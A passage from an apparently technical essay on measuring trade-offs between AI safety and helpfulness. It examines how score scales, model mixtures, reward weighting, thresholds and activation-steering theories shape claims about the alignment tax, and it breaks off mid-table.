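When two versions of the same original model are scored on the same test, the order of their scores is enough to show which has the smaller alignment tax. If the original scored *h*₀ and the two versions scored *h*₁ and *h*₂, the first loss is smaller exactly when *h*₁ is greater than *h*₂. Order also determines the sign of a tax, which depends only on whether the score fell. Comparing a loss in mathematics with a loss in coding, or losses from two different starting models, requires equal units.

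A percentage loss is meaningful only on a scale with a meaningful zero. An alignment tax measured in compute can be given as a percentage because compute has a natural zero, but a percentage tax on an Elo rating is meaningless because the Elo scale has none. The percentage also depends on what is counted. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is an 11% loss of correct answers and a 100% increase in errors.

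### Gains per unit of loss

Some measures divide the change in one quantity by the change in another. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) study how training or prompting a model towards one value, such as security, changes its judgements about other values. They ask the model to rate actions from 1 to 5, convert the ratings to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and reverse the sign for an action that violates the value. One of their measures divides the average change in another value by the size of the gain in the target value.

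If every rating supporting the target value rises from 3 to 4, and every rating supporting another value falls from 5 to 4, the ratio with the published labels is −0.5/0.5, or −1. If we relabel the ratings −1, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, the ratio becomes −0.75/0.25, or −3, so the measured side effect triples even though the model's answers are the same.

Chen and Shen use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how the values change together, partly because the ratings are ordinal. This is a sensible precaution, but they rank the changes in score, and relabelling the ratings can alter the order of those changes. A change from 2 to 4 is larger than a change from 4 to 5 under the published labels (1 against 0.5) but smaller under the new ones (0.5 against 0.75).

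Claims about shape can also rest on a ratio. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its own answers over up to 20 cycles and measured how far the answers drifted from the originals. Their Capability Alignment Ratio, which compares capability gains with drift, starts near 1, falls to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, then levels off. They conclude that early improvements require little drift and later ones require more.

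The drift index is a weighted average of changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the distribution of responses. Its weights are formally defined as those that best rank answers experts judged to have drifted above answers they judged not to have. Any strictly increasing transformation of the index would rank the answers equally well, so the calibration gives no reason to treat equal differences in the index as equal amounts of drift.

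The scale used for drift can change whether later gains in quality appear to require more drift. In an invented example, quality rises from 0.68 to 0.74 and then to 0.77, while drift rises from 0 to 0.20 and then to 0.35. The gain in quality per unit of drift falls from 0.30 in the first step to 0.20 in the second. If we replace drift with its square root, the gain per unit rises from 0.13 to 0.21, so the second step appears to require less drift for the same gain in quality.

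Sahoo and colleagues' comparison between types of task is more robust. Truthfulness improved by 0.026 with an average drift of 0.354, while code improved by 0.123 and mathematics by 0.116, both with less drift. Because truthfulness improved least and drifted most, the comparison doesn't need a ratio, but it does assume that scores and drift are comparable across the three types of task.

### The trend line and persistence on ToolEmu

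In the main experiments, Plaut trained four small open models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. Doing this at two training strengths produced 40 models. Plaut plotted each model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness and found a negative linear correlation with an *R*² of 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation. Training for both at once also produced points near this line.

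*R*² depends on the spacing of the scores. If four models have safety scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and helpfulness scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, *R*² is 1. Changing the top safety score from 3 to 10 lowers it to 0.77, which happens to match Plaut's value.

Counting pairs of models gives a measure that relabelling can't change. The ten trained versions of Phi 4, one of the four original models, form 45 pairs. On Plaut's scores, averaged over both judges, the more helpful model is less safe in 35 pairs and safer in the other ten. This supports a general tendency towards a trade-off, but also shows that training sometimes produced a model that was better than another on both axes.

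Because of those ten pairs, no order-preserving relabelling of the scores can put all the Phi 4 versions on one falling line, and an extreme relabelling can change the linear correlation from negative to positive. If we set helpfulness scores below 1.95 close to 0 and those above it close to 1, and do the same with safety scores at 2.3, the correlation becomes about 0.2. Few people would choose such labels, but the order of the scores alone doesn't exclude them.

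Plaut's headline result is that 84% of the safety gains persisted when helpfulness training followed safety training. If *S*(H), *S*(S,H) and *S*(S) are the safety scores after helpfulness training alone, after safety and then helpfulness training, and after safety training alone, persistence is

[*S*(S,H) − *S*(H)] / [*S*(S) − *S*(H)].

A persistence of 0 means the later training erased the safety gains, and 1 means it left them intact. Persistence is a ratio of differences, so it has a definite value on an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, we can label the lowest of the three scores 0, the highest 1 and the middle one any number *p* between them, which makes the persistence *p*. Here are three sets of labels for Phi 4 at the stronger setting.

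| Labels | Helpfulness only | Safety, then helpfulness | Safety only | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.55 | 2.39 | 2.66 | 76% |
| Relabelled | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Relabelled | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |

Averaging over the four models doesn't remove this dependence on the scale. At the stronger setting, stretching the safety axis between 1.6 and 1.9 brings all four values close to 100%. Stretching it between 1.98 and 2.06, much more between 2.22 and 2.38, and much more again between 2.40 and 2.45 brings all four close to 0%. Intermediate relabellings of the axis can give the average any value in between. Plaut's 95% confidence interval of 79% to 90% accounts for variation in tasks, judges and training runs, but not for uncertainty about the scale.

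The middle score does keep its position relative to the other two. If persistence lies between 0 and 1, the later training undid some of the safety gain but not all of it. Values below 0 or above 1 also stay there. This partly preserves Plaut's contrast between safety and helpfulness. On average, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted when safety training came second. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had negative helpfulness persistence at both settings, meaning that the initial helpfulness training left it no more helpful than safety training alone, although the difference at the stronger setting could easily be noise.

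For Phi 4, the retained gain is 0.84 of a grade and the lost gain is 0.27. Persistence would fall below one half, overturning the conclusion, only if an average unit in the lost part of the scale were worth over three times as much as one in the retained part below it. A user who needs almost no risk might value the grades that way, but this is a much more specific objection than saying that the scale is ordinal.

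### What figures in familiar units describe

Someone who publishes a tax in percentage points can reasonably object that the unit is well known and that nobody proposes to rescale it nonlinearly. As a count of answers on one test, the tax is a fact, and it is useful to anyone who cares about those or similar questions. A slope can be equally concrete. For example, a model might refuse ten more harmful requests on one test and complete five fewer tasks on another. A claim that this exchange rate got worse would then be true or false as a statement about the two counts.

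Mean grades are less familiar units, but they can still describe a result. The 84% on ToolEmu means that later helpfulness training undid about a sixth of the increase in the average safety grade, which came from two particular judges using labels from 0 to 3. It doesn't mean that the models kept 84% of their safety, or that they still avoided 84% of the harm they had learned to avoid.

Measuring the same results in two familiar units can lead to opposite descriptions. Suppose stricter training raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, while its helpfulness falls from 80 to 78 and then to 77.

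| Helpfulness lost | 90% to 99% refused | 99% to 99.9% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Per percentage point | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Per unit of log-odds | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The second step is five times as steep as the first in percentage points, but about half as steep in log-odds. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that the trade-off "gets steeper" has to specify the unit. Judging whether the second step is a worse trade-off for a developer also requires a reason for using that unit, such as that each harmful answer does about the same damage.

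## Mixing models and weighting the two scores

The curvature of a frontier matters in practice when a developer divides requests among several models or picks a model by a weighted sum of its scores. Both methods add or average scores, so they require scores that do more than rank the models.

### Sending each request to a random model

Suppose a tester measures the share of harmless tasks that three invented models complete and the share of harmful requests that they refuse.

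| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the frontier. Now suppose the developer tosses a coin for each request and sends it to A or B. A completes 90% of its half of the harmless tasks and B completes 30% of the other half, which makes 60% overall. The refusal rate also averages 60%, so the mixture scores (0.6, 0.6) and dominates C.

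If A receives a share *p* of the requests and B receives the rest, each of the mixture's scores is *p* times A's score plus (1 − *p*) times B's. Varying *p* traces the straight line between A and B. With more models, mixtures fill the convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. *RouterBench* (2024) uses the hull to compare systems that choose between language models by cost and quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls the hull's edge the "blind-mixing baseline", because anyone can reach it without knowledge of the requests. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* applies the same construction to classifiers.

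If we count every mixture as a model in the comparison, the frontier must be straight or concave. Every point on the line between two frontier points is also a mixture, so the frontier can't dip below that line. Each further gain in safety of the same size therefore reduces helpfulness by at least as much as the one before. Someone who reports "diminishing returns" on such a frontier is reporting something that would be true of any set of models.

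How far a system scores above the blind-mixing line is a real finding. *RouteLMT* (2026) studies translation systems that send some requests to a large model and the rest to a small one. It reports diminishing returns as the large model's share grows, because the requests that benefit most go to it first. Any router that correctly ranked requests by expected benefit would show this pattern. The informative result is that the learned routers beat simple rules based on features such as text length. Distance above the line is also informative for safety. If a classifier correctly sends 80% of harmless tasks to A and 80% of harmful requests to B, the combined system scores 0.78 on both axes, well above the 0.6 it would score by choosing between the models with a coin toss.

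The frontier of mixtures is concave under any item-level scoring. A mixture's responses come from its component models, so its mean grade is the weighted average of their means, whatever numbers we assign to the grades. If we rescale the final scores, the mixture's score may no longer be this average. For example, if we square both scores, A becomes (0.81, 0.09), B becomes (0.09, 0.81) and the coin-toss mixture becomes (0.36, 0.36), which is below (0.45, 0.45), the midpoint between A and B. The frontier of mixtures then bends inward, although the coin-toss mixture still dominates C.

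Elo scores behave like average win rates converted to a nonlinear scale. Against an opponent rated 0, a model rated 400 wins 91% of comparisons and a model rated 0 wins 50%. An even mixture of the two models wins 70%, which corresponds to a rating of 151, not the average rating of 200. Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee a concave frontier on an Elo plot.

Repeated attacks have a similar effect. Suppose one model always refuses a harmful request and another complies 10% of the time. If the developer chooses between them by coin toss at every attempt, the mixture complies 5% of the time and has an 8% chance of withstanding 50 attempts. Assigning each user permanently to one model raises that chance to 50%, but attackers can reduce it again by opening new accounts.

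### Which rescalings protect a model from mixtures

The developer could instead toss the coin once and release the winning model to everybody. If a model's benefit isn't proportional to its rates, the developer should average the benefits rather than the rates. The table shows what happens to C under four ways of turning a rate into a benefit, each applied to both axes.

| Benefit | Average of A and B on each axis | C on each axis | Does the lottery dominate C? |
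|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Square of the rate | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Logarithm of the rate | −0.65 | −0.60 | No |
| Log-odds | 0.67 | 0.20 | Yes |

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2026), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, prove a general theorem about such rescalings. It concerns the set of options that no mixture dominates:

- A rescaling never adds an option to this set, in any finite comparison, if and only if it transforms each axis separately by a convex, strictly increasing function, such as squaring positive scores.
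- A rescaling never removes an option if and only if it transforms each axis separately by a concave, strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm. (The only exception is a rescaling that gives every option the same score.)

One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a concave function *f*, the average of *f* over several scores is never more than *f* of their average. If a mixture dominates C after the rescaling, the average of *f* is at least *f*(C's score) on each axis and higher on one. By concavity, the same is true of *f* of the average. Since *f* is increasing, the mixture already dominated C before the rescaling.

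For the other direction, Curello and colleagues use three options arranged like A, B and C. If *f* isn't concave, there are two scores for which the average of their *f* values is higher than *f* at their midpoint. One option gets the high score on the first axis and the low score on the second, another gets the reverse, and the third gets the midpoint on both. No mixture of the first two dominates the third before the rescaling, but an even mixture does afterwards.

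An interval scale is enough to determine which models survive mixing. Changing the scale's zero and unit is a linear transformation, which is both convex and concave, so it can neither add models to the surviving set nor remove them. Converting rates to log-odds could do either, because the log-odds function is concave below 50% and convex above it.

### What a weighted sum can select

Curello and colleagues cite a result that, when finitely many models are compared, no mixture dominates a given model if and only if some pair of positive weights gives that model the highest weighted sum of the two scores.

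We can check this for C. With weight *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on safety, A scores 0.3 + 0.6*w* and B scores 0.9 − 0.6*w*. These always average 0.6, so at least one of them reaches 0.6, while C always scores 0.55. No weights select C. But if we add the logarithms with equal weights, C scores −1.20 and A and B score −1.31, so C wins. It does so for any weight on helpfulness between about 45% and 55%. (If the developer can also mix A and B request by request, the mixture's rates of 0.6 beat C on logarithms too.)

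This matters for training because developers often combine several rewards into one. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), for example, trains a reward model to predict a separate score for each aim, then combines the scores into a single reward. If A, B and C were the only possible models, a developer who tried every weighting would get B over one range of weightings and A over the rest. The gap between A and B wouldn't show that nothing in between was possible. If training found the best model for each weighting, the models that appeared would also form a straight or concave frontier in the units of the rewards, so finding a concave frontier this way wouldn't be a discovery either.

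A language model can vary its answers at random, so one model could in principle imitate a mixture of A and B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) relies on a proof that when policies can randomize, their attainable average scores form a convex shape with flat sides. Weighted sums can then reach the whole frontier, but they give little control over where on a flat part the model ends up. Equal weights score A, B and every mixture of them the same, and any other weights favour one end.

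*ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that rival training methods covered only a limited part of the frontier on a helpful-assistant task, and attributes this to their use of weighted sums. That explanation seems incomplete for models that can randomize. The gaps could also come from flat stretches of the frontier, or from training that doesn't reach the best model for each weighting.

Weights are meaningful only relative to the units of the rewards, because doubling every safety reward has the same effect as doubling the weight on safety. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a model trained hard on one set of weights falls short if the weights are later changed to favour different responses.

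### Rescaling rewards before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose rescaling the reward. They choose a reference response for each prompt, use the reward model to estimate the chance that people would prefer a new response to it, and train on the logarithm of that chance instead of the raw reward.

If the judgements of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, adding the logarithms of its chances of beating the reference on each gives the logarithm of its chance of beating the reference on both.

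| | Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | Chance of beating the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw rewards above the references | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Second response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

Suppose one response scores 90% on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and a second scores 99% on harmlessness and 45% on helpfulness. Raw rewards are log-odds, so the two responses have exactly the same total reward, and training on the raw sum doesn't favor either one. Training on the sum of the logarithms of the two percentages instead, with a standard penalty for departing from the original model, multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by about 1.8.

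In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the new rewards produced better combined results on the two aims at every strength of the penalty, as measured by a separate evaluator model. The rescaling applies to each response, so it changes the values that training averages. It also requires choosing a reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the reward that 85% of the original model's responses to the prompt fall below. Improvements above the reference soon add little to the rescaled reward, so a different reference produces a different trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

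### Chebyshev weighting

In Chebyshev weighting, the developer picks an ideal point better than every model on both axes, such as (1, 1) here, and multiplies each model's shortfall from that point on each axis by a weight. The developer then chooses the model whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the worst shortfall is 0.7 for both A and B and 0.45 for C, so the developer chooses C.

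Suitable weights exist for every model on the frontier. If we set each weight to 1 divided by the chosen model's shortfall on that axis, both of its weighted shortfalls equal 1. Another model can match or beat this only if it is at least as good on both axes. If such a model had different scores, it would dominate the chosen one, which is impossible because the chosen model is on the frontier. For C, both weights are 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

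A dominated model can still tie for the win. A fourth model at (0.55, 0.8) would dominate C, but with equal weights both have a worst shortfall of 0.45. Neussel and Stein therefore describe the winners as the *weakly* nondominated options, those that no other option beats on both axes. This description holds for a frontier of any shape, unlike the result for weighted sums.

Monotone rescaling therefore can't change which frontier models Chebyshev weighting can reach, but it can change which one a given pair of weights selects. If we cube the safety scores and keep the weights equal, the worst shortfalls become 0.97 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.83 for C, so the weighting selects B. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each reward by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, so the meaning of its weights depends on what the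 system has already tried.

Training may not find every point that the theorem shows is reachable. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), which tests methods for training agents on several rewards, Chebyshev weighting found some solutions that weighted sums missed, but didn't recover the whole frontier with 11 settings of the weights. Chebyshev weighting isn't needed when there is no trade-off. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searches for better versions of the software that runs an AI agent, and in the last round on one benchmark, a single version was best on both aims.

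### Hypervolume and knee points

Researchers often compare two training methods by their hypervolume. On a plot with two axes, this is the area between a reference point and all the combinations of scores that at least one of a method's models matches or beats. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), for instance, uses hypervolume to find that a smoothed form of Chebyshev weighting is the most robust option on strongly convex frontiers.

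Suppose one method produces A and B, and another produces a single model M at (0.65, 0.65). Then no model from one method dominates a model from the other.

| Scores and reference point | Area for A and B | Area for M |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, from (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Both scores squared, from (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Original scores, from (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0.12 |

Either squaring the scores or moving the reference point reverses the result. The comparison is reliable only when, for every model from one method, the other method has a model that matches or dominates it. The second method's region then contains the first's, and it still does after any monotone rescaling of the scores.

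*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) uses a related measure, the average height of the hull over a range of costs. Costs are in dollars, and a mixture's average cost is the weighted average of its parts' costs, so the width of that range has a clear meaning, which the width of a safety axis often lacks.

A common way to find a frontier's knee is to draw a line between its two ends and take the model furthest above that line. If the ends are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is the model with the highest sum of helpfulness and safety.

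| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.22 |

Squaring the safety scores moves the knee of the frontier from K to L, although the ends stay in place.

### Combined scores that need only order

A single score that combined helpfulness and safety without using the size of the gaps between values of either would avoid these problems. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews which formulas can do this. Which formulas qualify depends on whether the two scores share a scale.

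If the scores share a scale, any relabelling has to apply to all of them at once. Even then, relabelling can change which model has the higher average, as it can with graded ratings. It cannot change how models compare on the minimum, the maximum or, for an odd number of scores, the median. With two scores, the minimum, the maximum and either score alone are the only formulas that keep their comparisons under relabelling, never fall when a score rises, and always return a value on the original scale.

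Ranking by the minimum of the two scores would put C above A and B, since C's lower score is 0.55 and theirs is 0.3. But this assumes that completing 55% of harmless tasks is as good as refusing 55% of harmful requests. ToolEmu grades both safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3, but someone would still have to show that a safety grade of 2 is worth as much as a helpfulness grade of 2.

If the scales are unrelated, we can relabel one without changing the other. Adding 10 to every safety score makes helpfulness the minimum for every model, so A then ranks first. Marichal and Mesiar report that allowing this kind of relabeling leaves only formulas that depend on a single axis, which they call dictatorial, and formulas that give every model the same score.

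This is because order alone doesn't show how large a conflict is. Suppose X is more helpful than Y, and Y is safer. Relabelling each axis separately, while preserving its order, can turn this pair into any other pair that conflicts in the same direction. If the combined score ranks X above Y, it must therefore rank the more helpful model higher in every conflict, and if it ranks Y above X, it must always rank the safer model higher.

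Letting X and Y tie doesn't help, because then all conflicting models must tie. A model at (1, 3) would tie with one at (3, 2) and with one at (2, 1), so the models at (3, 2) and (2, 1) would tie with each other even though the first dominates the second.

This is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 voting theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He required a rule to work for every set of rankings, follow any unanimous preference, and rank two options using only how voters rank those two. Only dictatorships meet all three conditions. Here the two axes are the voters and the models are the options, so unanimity means that a model better on both axes ranks higher.

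We could let other models affect the comparison by giving a model a point for every model it beats on each axis. A, B and C then tie on 2 points each. But if we add a poor model at (0.4, 0.2), A and C rise to 4 points and B rises only to 3, because B is less helpful than the new model. This score uses only the order of the models on each axis, but it now ranks B below A and C only because of a model that A and C both dominate.

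### Choosing by a fixed threshold

A developer can also set a floor for safety and choose the most helpful model that meets it. With a floor of 0.5, that model is C. Every frontier model can be chosen this way, because setting the floor at a model's own safety score selects it. Monotone rescaling doesn't change the choice, as long as the floor is rescaled with the safety score. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the floor adds information that the two rankings don't contain.

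Thresholds also work for individual responses. If a judge grades each response on safety and helpfulness, a developer can report the share of responses that score at least 2 on both. This share doesn't change when the grades are relabelled, and it distinguishes a model whose safe answers are also helpful from one whose safe answers are useless.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models to maximize one aim while keeping the others above adjustable floors. Its method learns directly from people's choices between pairs of responses. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter models dominated the baselines in the paper's tests.

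A floor on an average still allows mixing models. If the developer sends two-thirds of requests to A and the rest to B, the mixture scores (0.7, 0.5). It meets the floor and is more helpful than C, although A refuses only 30% of the harmful requests it receives. If the developer instead requires every model in a mixture to meet the floor, A is excluded and C is again the most helpful choice.

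## Testing theories that predict the shape of the frontier

Order alone can't show whether a frontier is straight, concave or convex, but some theories predict a definite curve from what happens inside a language model. The two examples here start from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Wolf, Wies and colleagues predict how alignment and helpfulness change as a developer pushes the activations in a chosen direction (*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, 2024; later version a 2025 workshop paper). Young predicts that the frontier between safety and capability is part of an ellipse.

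### Alignment and helpfulness under steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Wolf and colleagues recorded a model's activations on 128 pairs of contrasting texts, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and found the direction in which the pairs differed most. They added a vector in that direction to the activations at several layers while the model answered. The length of the vector is the steering strength, *r*.

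They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the behaviour being steered. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Steering changes the last layer's activations by an amount proportional to its strength, λ*r*.
2. On questions about the behaviour, each unit of that change raises the internal score of every aligned answer by at least Δ relative to every misaligned answer.
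3. On unrelated questions, the change moves the internal scores of the likely answers up or down at random, without favouring the correct one.

A language model turns internal scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Steering therefore multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλ*r*), which means that the log-odds rise at least in proportion to *r*. If alignment starts at *B*₀, converting the log-odds back to alignment gives

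alignment ≥ tanh(Δλ*r*/2 + arctanh *B*₀).

The function tanh is S-shaped. It is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at −1 and 1. (The theorem as stated leaves out the division by 2, but the proof includes it.)

For helpfulness, let *P*₀ be the original probability of the correct answer and *P*ᵢ that of each wrong answer. Let *y*ᵢ be the amount by which a unit of steering raises a wrong answer's score relative to the correct one's. Then

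helpfulness = *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + Σ*P*ᵢe^(*y*ᵢ*r*)).

Some of the *y*ᵢ are positive and others negative. Because the exponential curves upwards, a rise adds more to the sum than an equal fall takes away. From this Wolf and colleagues derive an upper bound of the form

helpfulness ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)*a*(1 + *br*²)),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants and *a* is at most one half. They conclude that alignment rises linearly while helpfulness falls quadratically, so that light steering is a good bargain.

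An upper bound on helpfulness can't show that light steering reduces helpfulness only slightly, because actual helpfulness may fall well below the bound. Even with no steering, when *P*₀ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.25, the bound is 86%, although the model answers correctly 60% of the time.

The exact formula gives better support. For a single question, the slope at zero steering is −*P*₀Σ*P*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, which usually isn't zero. But if steering is as likely to help the correct answer as to hurt it, these slopes average to zero over many questions.

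In a hypothetical example, each question has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and a model gives the correct one a 90% probability. Each unit of steering raises the wrong answer's score relative to the correct answer's by 0.4 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest. Without steering, the model refuses 25% of harmful requests, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal.

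| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Gain in points | Average chance of a correct answer | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | – | 90.00% | – |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 10.5 | 89.86% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 22.5 | 89.42% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 46.1 | 87.71% | 2.29 |

Doubling the strength roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss, as the theory predicts. But the loss depends on how good the model was at the start. If it had started with a 30% chance of answering correctly, a strength of 1 would have raised the average to 30.7%, because random shifts between two answers pull the average towards 50%.

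### What the experiments measured

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements. They steered its safety-trained chat version the opposite way. Each test used 100 instructions or statements. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the alignment score.

To measure helpfulness, they used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The average probability of the correct option peaked near zero steering and fell with stronger steering towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. The chat model's performance on a coding test also peaked near zero. They ran similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which, like the other models they tested, is small and old.

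The predicted curves fit the results well when Wolf and colleagues chose the constants to match. When they estimated the constants separately, from the activations, the agreement was poorer. For Δλ, which sets how fast alignment rises, the fitted values were 0.5 to 3 and the separate estimates 0.1 to 0.4. If they fitted the formula without the division by 2, the gap is twice as wide. They attribute the gap to the separate estimate covering the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in alignment happens in a narrower range. For the constant behind the fall in helpfulness, the ranges overlap slightly (0.33 to 0.66 against 0.1 to 0.4). So the experiments support the general shapes better than they support the mechanism.

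The straight line for harmful instructions has a simpler explanation. In that test the model always gave its most likely answer, so it switched between complying with and refusing each instruction at a particular steering strength. Wolf and colleagues explain that the average formed a straight line because these flip points were evenly spread. The line's shape therefore depends partly on which instructions were tested. If ten instructions flip at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 2.5, the refusal rate climbs steadily. If the same model and steering were tested on ten harder instructions that all flip between 2 and 2.5, the refusal rate would stay at zero until 2 and then rise sharply.

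### Which claims about steering need units

In the example, refusals rise almost linearly as a percentage and exactly linearly in log-odds. But if a model starts by refusing 1% of harmful requests, steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3 raise that rate to 2.7%, 6.9% and 16.9%. The percentage rises by more at each step, while the log-odds still rise by 1. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a model with alignment close to −1 needs some steering before the linear part begins.

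Whether the gain in alignment is "linear" and the loss of helpfulness "quadratic" also depends on how one measures the steering. Wolf and colleagues note that they could assume only that the change in activations grows with *r*, not that it is proportional to *r*. Under that weaker assumption, neither curve has to keep its shape when plotted against *r*. Plotting helpfulness against alignment removes *r* and shows a loss of helpfulness proportional to the square of the gain in alignment. That curve is concave, but relabelling the safety scores can straighten it, just as squaring them straightened the curve 100 − *s*².

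The claim that the first small step barely reduces helpfulness is more robust. It requires the curve to have zero slope at the unsteered model, and most smooth relabellings preserve that. But it assumes that the shifts are random. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are related to refusal, so steering towards refusal may make the helpful answer less likely every time. If helpfulness is measured on such questions, even the first step would then reduce it in proportion to the step's size.

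The directions of change, up for alignment and down for helpfulness, stay the same under any increasing relabelling of the model's final scores, but relabelling each question's score before averaging can change at least one of them. In the example, steering improves the model's chances of a correct answer on half of the questions and worsens them on the other half. If we average the odds of a correct answer instead of its probability, helpfulness at strength 1 rises from 9 to 9.7. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by sampling one answer per question and marking it right or wrong.

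### Later measurements of steering

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reached similar curves by another route. In their simplified model, which has learned its training data perfectly, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text, grows with the square of the strength near zero. We should expect this because a perfectly trained model has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its data, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. The argument doesn't assume random shifts, but it covers only scores that the unsteered model already optimizes, and a helpfulness score may not be one.

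They then tested eleven language models. In all of them, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength but levelled off at high strengths, so the quadratic rule holds only for light steering. Cross-entropy levels off because the network rescales its activations to a standard size, so a large enough steering vector swamps everything else and the output stops depending on the prompt. The concept's probability mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where the steered model's most likely next words were punctuation marks.

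*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides of the trade-off in log-odds. It pairs each prompt with two answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite. "Preference" is the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's, and "utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. If the probabilities are 3% and 1%, preference is ln 3, or 1.10, and utility is ln(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. Separating the two measures this way assumes that the chance of a valid answer doesn't depend on whether the model prefers the concept or its opposite.

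In two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, preference rose roughly linearly under light steering, then bent and levelled off, while utility peaked near zero steering. Xu and colleagues' formulas usually account for over 95% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the preference formula has up to nine fitted constants. If utility peaks near zero steering but not exactly at it, the slope for the unsteered model isn't zero, so a small step in one direction slightly improves utility.

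Even the predicted directions have exceptions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some steering vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cross-entropy of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 rose at higher strengths under uniform steering, but it fell as strength increased under two more controlled methods, at least for steering towards compassion. No relabelling of cross-entropy could turn that fall into a rise, so the rule that stronger steering makes a model worse seems to depend on the method.

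### Young's ellipse

Young's theory covers any small change to a model's activations, including changes from training. It assumes that moving the activations in a particular direction makes the model safer. A benchmark's capability direction is the direction in which a small movement raises its score fastest. Training can move the activations by a distance of at most *B*, a limit that represents the usual penalty on departing too far from the original model.

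The safety gain, Δ*S*, is the distance moved in the safety direction. The capability change, Δ*C*, is the distance moved in the capability direction, and is negative if capability falls. Let α be the angle between the two directions. Suppose we move the full distance *B* at an angle φ from the capability direction, turning towards the safety direction. Then

Δ*C* = *B* cos φ and Δ*S* = *B* cos(α − φ).

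Expanding the second cosine gives *B* cos φ cos α + *B* sin φ sin α. Since *B* cos φ is Δ*C* and *B* sin φ is √(*B*² − Δ*C*²), we get Young's formula for the largest safety gain at each level of capability:

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

This is part of an ellipse. If α is 120° and *B* = 1, then cos α = −0.5 and sin α = 0.87. Safety can rise by 0.87 with no change in capability. Giving up 0.1 of capability raises the safety gain to 0.91, and giving up 0.5 raises it to 1, the maximum. The first 0.1 of capability given up adds 0.046 to the safety gain, but the last 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5, adds only 0.006.

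Young defines the tax rate as cos²α when there is one capability. A rate of 0 is supposed to mean that safety can increase without any loss of capability, and a rate of 1 that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. The table shows what the formula implies for *B* = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at maximum safety | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
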